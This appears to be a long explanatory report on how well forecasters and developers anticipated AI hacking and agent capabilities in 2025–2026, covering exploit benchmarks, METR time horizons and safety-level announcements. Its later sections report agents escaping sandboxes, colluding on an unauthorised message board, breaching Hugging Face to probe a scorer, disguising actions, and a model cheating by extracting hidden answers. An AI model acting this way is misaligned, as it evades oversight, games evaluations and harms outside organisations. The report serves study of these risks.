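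In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that o3 had found a zero-day in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. He had been examining part of the kernel by hand and was testing o3 on a flaw he had already found there. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, told it what kind of flaw to look for and ran the same request 100 times.

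o3 found the known flaw in 8 runs. In 66 it concluded that the code had no flaw, and it also produced 28 false alarms. (The numbers add up to 102, probably because a few runs produced more than one report.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. The model found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but while reading the other reports, Heelan found a similar flaw he had not known about. He estimated that there was about one useful report for every 50 that were noise.

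At least one of ten independent runs would find the known flaw 57% of the time, but someone still has to recognise the correct report. In the smaller test about one report in five was right, and at a ratio of 1 to 50 an expert has to reject some 50 reports for each real discovery. Heelan could do this because he knew the code well. A few of the reports also showed him that the fix he had proposed for his original flaw was insufficient.

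The discovery is technically compatible with OpenAI's rating, because Heelan reported a flaw, not a working exploit, and an expert chose the code and checked the output. But someone who read only that o3 was below High would not have learned that it was already useful to vulnerability researchers, which was Heelan's main conclusion. He wrote that earlier models had never quite lived up to the hope or the hype on real problems, and that reading o3's report shifted his expectations. There is no record that OpenAI was surprised.

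### Firefox and Claude Opus 4.6

Scores on hacking tests rose quickly over the following months. OpenAI's models scored 27% on one set of puzzles in August 2025 and 76% in November, and the company said it was preparing for new models to reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

Anthropic wanted a harder test than the existing benchmarks and chose the web browser Firefox. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, published on 6 March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities and were surprised by how many it managed. Since those might have been in the model's training data, they then had it look for new ones. In two weeks it found 22, of which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated 14 as high severity. Those 14 equalled almost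 a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025.

Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting the vulnerabilities than at finding them. Ben Asher and colleagues ran several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, and got two working exploits. Both were crude and worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that limits the damage a malicious web page can do. The post concluded that defenders had the advantage for now, but that the gap between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was unlikely to last very long at the current rate of progress.

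GPT-4 had shown the opposite pattern two years earlier, when it could exploit most of the flaws in a set but rarely find them. Much of the difference probably comes from the software being tested. A flaw in a small web application can be fairly simple to exploit once someone has described it, whereas an exploit for a modern browser has to get past several layers of protection. Whether a model is better at finding flaws or exploiting them can therefore depend on the target.

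### From two exploits to 181

On 7 April 2026, a month after the Firefox post, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It decided against a general release, largely because of the model's hacking ability, and gave access to selected organisations to help them secure important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a repeat of the Firefox test, in which Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts.

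The model also found zero-days in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find serious flaws and had a working exploit the next morning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes 250 Firefox trials, five starting from each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. If the 181 successes came from these trials, as they appear to have, the success rate was 72%. But almost every success relied on the same two vulnerabilities, whichever group the model started from. Overall, Mythos Preview could exploit four different vulnerabilities, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably.

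The figure of 181 therefore counts successful attempts, not separate holes in Firefox. The 250 trials were also far from independent. Nearly every trial let the model fall back on the same two flaws, so learning to exploit just those two would raise its success rate from close to zero to a large majority of trials. Anthropic ran the test again without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. As in the March test, the browser's sandbox was switched off, and Mozilla had already patched the flaws in the next version of Firefox.

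Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which they attributed to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible, since writing an exploit is a kind of programming with a result that a machine can check. Outsiders can't confirm it, however, because Anthropic has not published the tasks it trained the model on, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out that some of them were security problems.

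A developer can expect an ability that it did not train for, so the remark is not necessarily an admission of surprise. OpenAI did not train GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, but it built the model partly to see whether that ability would improve. Anthropic had tested its earlier models for hacking skills, so it was at least looking for improvement in this area.

### Whether the March post was a forecast

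In March, Ben Asher and four colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the gap was unlikely to last, and they were proved right within five weeks. This would be one of the more successful predictions by a developer, except that Anthropic had already been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally for ten days, since 24 February, according to the system card. All five also worked on the April post about the model.

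The March post may still have been a genuine forecast. It bases its claim on the general rate of progress and refers to what "future language models" might do. The April post describes its findings as the work of "the past month", which suggests the main security testing began around the date of the March post. The version in use in February may also have been weaker than the final one.

Public evidence also supported such a forecast. In January, Heelan (2026) had reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote more than 40 exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.2 solved all six of his test scenarios, which had various defences and goals, and Opus 4.5 solved four. A careful observer who had not heard of Mythos Preview could have guessed from these results that models would soon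 be able to exploit harder targets such as browsers.

On the other hand, Anthropic had a strong new model and a Firefox test ready to run on it, and someone had probably tried the two together before 6 March. If the researchers had already seen good results, their sentence was closer to a hint than a forecast. The published dates don't show whether they had. Even if it was a forecast, they predicted only the direction of change and gave no number or deadline.

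It was still useful to outsiders, who got 32 days' warning. The same post said that defenders had the advantage, but that may have been out of date inside Anthropic by the time the public read it.

### What Anthropic noticed during training

The system card also reports that early indications during training suggested Mythos Preview was likely to have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was concerned enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before giving a model to its staff, to check whether the model might damage the company's own systems.

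Anthropic published this account after the event, but the review it describes delayed an internal launch. Because the review was a preparation made at the time, it is somewhat stronger evidence than a recollection alone. It supports the view that Anthropic expected an unusually capable model. It gives little evidence about whether Anthropic expected hacking ability in particular, since the indications were general and the system card doesn't describe them.

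Anthropic also calculated how far the model departed from the company's previous trend. It adapted a method from Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability score, using item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In its usual form the expected result on a benchmark is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer can fit the abilities and difficulties together, even if most models have taken only some of the tests. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

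It then plotted its best models' scores over time, split the period at an earlier model and fitted a straight line to each part. The *slope ratio* is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's, so a ratio of 2 means progress was twice as fast. With Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models marked the split.

Having few data points can easily produce such a wide range. Suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year and a new model gains 5 points in two months. If the later period starts at the previous model, its slope is 30 points a year and the ratio is 3. If it starts six months earlier and those six months were on trend, the gain is 10 points in eight months, or 15 a year, and the ratio is 1.5.

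The shortage of hard benchmarks is another reason for caution. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its error bars large. An easy benchmark barely distinguishes between strong models. If a is 1, a model 5 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 99.3% and a model 6 units above it scores 99.8%. Anthropic also warned that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score, and said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

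A ratio above 1 means that extending the old trend would have given too low a forecast for Mythos Preview's general ability. It doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic was relying on that trend. After interviewing its human researchers, the company attributed the improvement to specific advances they had made, but admitted that this was the evidence it was least able to support in public. If that explanation is correct, some staff knew about the advances well before the announcement and had good reason to expect more than the trend implied.

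### The UK's attack simulation

The UK government's AI Security Institute has evaluated leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

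The Institute also built a simulated company network for models to attack. A complete attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the Institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The network in these tests was a fairly easy target because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but that its performance against well-defended systems was still unknown.

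By May the Institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, based on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the version tested in April had never done. Small improvements per step can greatly raise the success rate on a long task. If the first simulation's 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the overall rate from 30% to 60%. The April evaluation had described the model's limits accurately, but only for the version available at the time.

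### Three estimates of the pace

The AI Security Institute also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing. It labels each cyber task with the time a human expert would need, then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose time horizon is 16 minutes.

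In November 2025 the Institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also gave the 8-month figure. In February 2026 the Institute revised its estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied.

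The size of the departure is hard to measure because few tasks remained that the models could not solve. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt, and the longest task in the set is rated at 12 hours. At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years, but Mythos Preview appeared about half a year after Sonnet 4.5. However, six tasks are too few to establish a time horizon, and for most tasks in the set the Institute used expert guesses of how long a person would take rather than timed attempts.

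The faster estimate has some support. The figure of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 when any single model is left out. Results for software tasks from the research organisation METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months over a similar period. A separate study by Lyptus Research found that offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

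The Institute says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, so the curve was not a failed forecast. But the Institute tracks the pace to help governments prepare, and a government that had planned around the November figure would have underestimated progress. The Institute did not know whether the two new models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

### How large the jump was

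The measured improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview varies widely between tests. Two academic benchmarks give useful comparisons. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities, and its successor, ExploitGym, tests whether it can exploit 898 of them within two hours each. Anthropic reports the CyberGym scores in its system card, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the ExploitGym results.

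| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited as intended | 15 | 157 |
| UK simulation, attacks completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| UK simulation, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced in one attempt | 67% | 83% |

Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many exploits as Opus 4.6 in the Firefox test, but about 10 times as many on ExploitGym, which covers far more software. In the UK simulation it completed just over a third more steps. The tests that give credit only for a complete attack show the largest change, much as strict marking made GPT-3's progress in arithmetic look sudden. The measures that give partial credit suggest that Opus 4.6 had been closer to success than its two Firefox exploits indicated.

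That would have been hard to turn into a forecast. A developer who saw Opus 4.6 complete half the simulated attack could reasonably have expected the next model to do better, but those figures don't indicate that it would write exploits in most of its attempts at Firefox. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it forecast GPT-4's coding scores, and it left out the problems that smaller models almost never solved.

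Older models could do some of what Mythos Preview did if they had human help. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD without any human involvement after the first request. An outside security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it. In that case the new model's advantage was that it didn't need guidance, which matters a great deal to someone without the expertise to provide it and much less to an expert. Carlini and colleagues advised organisations without access to Mythos Preview to start looking for flaws with models already on sale.

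Mythos Preview found several flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it failed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans. It did write exploits that require an existing account on the machine. In tests by outside partners, it could not find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

Other evidence suggests that the jump was real and extended beyond the two Firefox flaws. In ExploitBench, a set of 41 old vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome, Mythos Preview took full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did so twice with its own tools. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, but the academics who created the benchmark checked the transcripts. Anthropic also reported that, in a separate test on 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built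 working exploits for 8.

The larger claims were still hard to check in April. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but that over 99% were still unpatched and describing them would put users at risk. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model had. Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of some of its unpublished reports and exploits. Others can later use these to confirm that it had the documents in April, but not that the flaws were as serious as it said.

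Carlini and colleagues also made recent progress seem slightly more abrupt than it was. They wrote that models could exploit only fairly simple vulnerabilities a few months earlier, and could not find any nontrivial ones a few months before that. But o3 had found the Linux flaw 11 months before their post, and Heelan's agents had written the 40 exploits in January.

### Expectations that can still be scored

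Anthropic's researchers tested how much money models could steal, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain. The total had doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5, and in 2025 the researchers expected the growth to level off eventually. Cheng and colleagues returned to that prediction in May 2026 and reported that the total had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5.

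The prediction said "eventually" without giving a date, so it was not wrong. It is also very unlikely to fail in the long run, because doubling every 0.7 months would multiply the total by more than 100,000 in a year. The updated test has only 12 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview exploited all of them and took about $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next best model.

The same post contains a more useful forecast, that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months, which means by late May 2027. Scoring it will require agreeing on what "widely available" means, since a developer can sell a model to everyone while blocking most of its hacking abilities.

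## Agents: longer tasks and unplanned conduct

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps. It uses tools such as a browser or a terminal, reads the results and decides what to do next. Agents produced the Firefox exploits and the Navier–Stokes proof. METR tracks the length of software tasks that agents can complete, and forecasters often extend its trend. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test, which is a kind of conduct that no measure of task length covers.

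### How METR measures a time horizon

Like the horizons for cyber tasks, METR's are measured in human working time, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. To get the human times, METR had people do the tasks and paid them extra for speed or success. It then took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, according to a review of its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

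Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the remaining steps. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If b is only 0.6, success falls more gradually and the 80% horizon is just six minutes.

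As tasks get longer, a real model's success rate can fall just as gradually. METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest it had published at the time. But METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, put the 80% horizon at 27 minutes, similar to those of older models.

### The trend as a forecast

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's later set of tasks. At the same rate, the horizon would have reached about 150 minutes nine months later (60 × 2^(9/7)). Opus 4.5 came out that November, and METR (2026) measured its horizon at 320 minutes on the same tasks, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

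The forecast was less than half the measured value and fell just below the interval. But the starting point was uncertain too, with an interval from 32 to 106 minutes. If these are 95% intervals and the two errors are independent, the horizon grew by a factor of between 2 and 14, a range that includes the trend's factor of 2.4. Progress was therefore probably faster than the trend, but the data from these two models aren't enough to establish that. The evidence is somewhat stronger than this calculation implies, because both models did the same tasks and some of the errors should cancel out.

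According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original report also noted that the doubling time might have shortened to between three and five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. That range would have predicted a time horizon of about 210 to 480 minutes for Opus 4.5, so METR's speculative alternative was more accurate than its headline figure.

When METR recalculated the trend in January 2026, it found that time horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for models released since 2024. Part of the change came from new tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new version of the test than on the old one, while the horizon of one GPT-4 model was 57% shorter. Measured human times matter most for the longest tasks, but METR had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

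Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose forecasts about mathematics also proved too low, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. She later reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, 12 hours in February would become nearly 70 by December.

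The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was also cautious. In spring 2026, its median forecast for the best 80% horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. METR's chart stood at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, so the forecast implied an improvement of only about 10% in almost eight months. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, that improvement would take four weeks. Some panellists may have answered before METR published the new value.

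These forecasts came from evaluators and outside experts, who tended to expect too little of the models. None came from a developer, so they don't show what Anthropic expected of its own models.

### Why the newest models have no firm value

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. As with the UK institute's cyber tasks, too few hard tasks were left for a firm estimate.

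OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added another problem in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
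| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to assess a model, but because the judgment relies on the trend, it can't be used to test the trend.

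In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, chosen mainly to show what it could do on long, difficult work. On 20 November METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

### What OpenAI assumed about its tests

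In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, including a research model it did not intend to release, on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit known vulnerabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI said it had tested and validated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company meant to keep agents isolated from one another in most of its tests.

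OpenAI gave these evaluations fewer safeguards than its products because it wanted to see what the models could do. It already used monitors on many training runs to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not use them on these evaluations. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not think its agents might leave the sandbox, because it would probably have switched on the monitors if it had.

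The agents found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

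Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, so the report doesn't cover the earlier training runs or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems by the agents under investigation.

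### Who noticed first

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led OpenAI to discover it. But some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert of 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
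| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and its repairs erase the message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

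OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July. It later said the leaders who handled the 5 July incident had not known about the message board or understood why the communication mattered. So the breach surprised the company, although people inside it had seen the behaviour that led to it.

METR had been too optimistic as well. On 26 June, the day before the alert, it wrote that OpenAI had noticed and reported cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol, and called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", meaning dangerous aims the developer did not intend. One reason it gave was OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models in use inside the company. METR also warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's monitoring worked on what it covered. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on records of the July tests,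 it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### Skill, behaviour and configuration

The agents' skill should have been the least surprising part. They combined previously unknown software flaws. Mythos Preview had shown in April that a model could find and exploit such flaws, and OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure this kind of ability. What the agents could do together was harder to foresee. Wijk and colleagues found that they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so a developer who tests agents one at a time will underestimate a group that can communicate.

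The agents' behaviour was more surprising, although OpenAI pointed out that researchers had seen AI systems cheat by exploiting faulty scoring rules for a decade. The scale and the cooperation were new. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues found small attempts to disguise what an agent was doing in about 7% of the transcripts. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and still joined it, while a few saw the message board and refused to take part.

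OpenAI now thinks the unauthorised communication came from training that taught agents to work in teams. It also found that the agents rarely gave up, even on hopeless tasks. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI arrived at them after the incident.

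Gebru and Bender (2026) argue in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that the summer's hacking incidents were security failures, and that calling the models "rogue" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. OpenAI's own findings give them some support. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot.

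Their argument does more to explain why the agents could get out than why they tried. Stronger isolation would have stopped the breach, but 700 agents would still have been willing to take part. The agents also used flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about, so the weakness was not simply a wrong setting.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that went back to April. The evaluations were misconfigured, so the breaches are weaker evidence that the models' conduct was unexpected. OpenAI strengthened its isolation after July, but on 20 September it stopped a training run because an agent had got around a limit on internet access.

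METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Agents on real research work

The incidents suggest that agents did more than developers expected, but their recorded everyday work is less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do on real research tasks. From data the companies released, he calculates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths inferred from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

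Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures look better at lower levels of reliability. The Russian technology site iXBT reports them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last two rows below are rough estimates that assume typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours and that success follows METR's curve.

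| | March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 55 minutes | about 140 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed, so Naam's claim of slow progress and OpenAI's claim of fast progress can both be right. The estimate is uncertain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

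OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Staff said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come mostly from people.

In its November tests, METR also found weaknesses in the models' judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

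In another report that month, however, METR concluded after 11 weeks of work at Anthropic that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty.

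That was more than some evaluators had expected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) The measure covers only tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on ordinary research.

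Outsiders can't resolve much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who took the findings much more seriously, also called for far more concrete evidence.

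## Capability levels that developers announced in advance

Between May 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several times that a model had reached, or might soon reach, a level of ability that their safety policies treat as dangerous. Most of these warnings are hard to score as predictions, even though they have dates and fixed definitions, because the developers were mainly deciding which safeguards to use.

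OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. In biology, a model is rated High if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. In cybersecurity, the threshold for High, which o3 did not reach, includes writing working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. A model reaches the next level, Critical, in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

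Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level is a set of safeguards that a model needs once it reaches certain capability thresholds.

| Date | What the developer wrote | Did the model exist? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 | Yes | Anthropic released it with ASL-3 safeguards |
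| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology | Not stated | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High on 17 July |
| November 2025 | OpenAI expected models to cross High in cybersecurity "in the near future" | Not stated | The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed below High |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity | Not stated | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February 2026 |
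| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra | Yes | OpenAI rated it Critical on 1 September |

### Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates Anthropic's announcement to 22 May. Until then the company had released all its models with ASL-2 safeguards, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that its policy requires stronger protection when a model reaches a threshold and also when, as with Opus 4, the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

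When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, three months before it activated ASL-3 protections, it concluded that the model did not need them but acknowledged a very real possibility that models in the near future would. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company then began preparing. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, filters that check prompts and answers in real time, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems, to slow down anyone trying to steal the model.

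Doing this much work shows that Anthropic took seriously the possibility that Opus 4 would cross the threshold, but not that its staff thought it probably would. The company said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's notice about biology

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) was firmer, stating that the company expected upcoming models to reach the High capability level, which o3 had not yet reached. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI's executives expected the same. In its notice, OpenAI gave no date or probability and acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

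ChatGPT agent came out 29 days later. It could use a browser and a terminal, and it belonged to the same family as o3, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI treated the model as High but wrote in its *ChatGPT agent system card* summary that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) could not say for sure either, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The model did appear riskier than its predecessors on certain tests, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating on the same terms.

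OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent only a month after the June notice, so it had probably done much of the training by the time it published the notice. OpenAI also said in the notice that it runs its safety tests during training to get early readings. The forecast may therefore have been partly a report of results that the public had not seen.

In June 2025, OpenAI predicted that its models would reach the High capability level. In July, it announced that it was treating one model as High without knowing whether the model had reached that level. The prediction was right about how OpenAI would rate a model, but the July rating can't confirm that the model had the predicted ability. Looking back in August 2026, OpenAI wrote only that its models had "approached" the threshold in June 2025.

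### From "the near future" to GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI first warned about cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card*, which rated that model below High but said OpenAI expected others to reach that level soon. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) cited the jump in its models' scores on hacking puzzles that autumn and said the company expected the trend to continue. Axios described this as a warning that new models were "likely" to pose a high risk, which is somewhat stronger than OpenAI's statement that it was planning as though they could.

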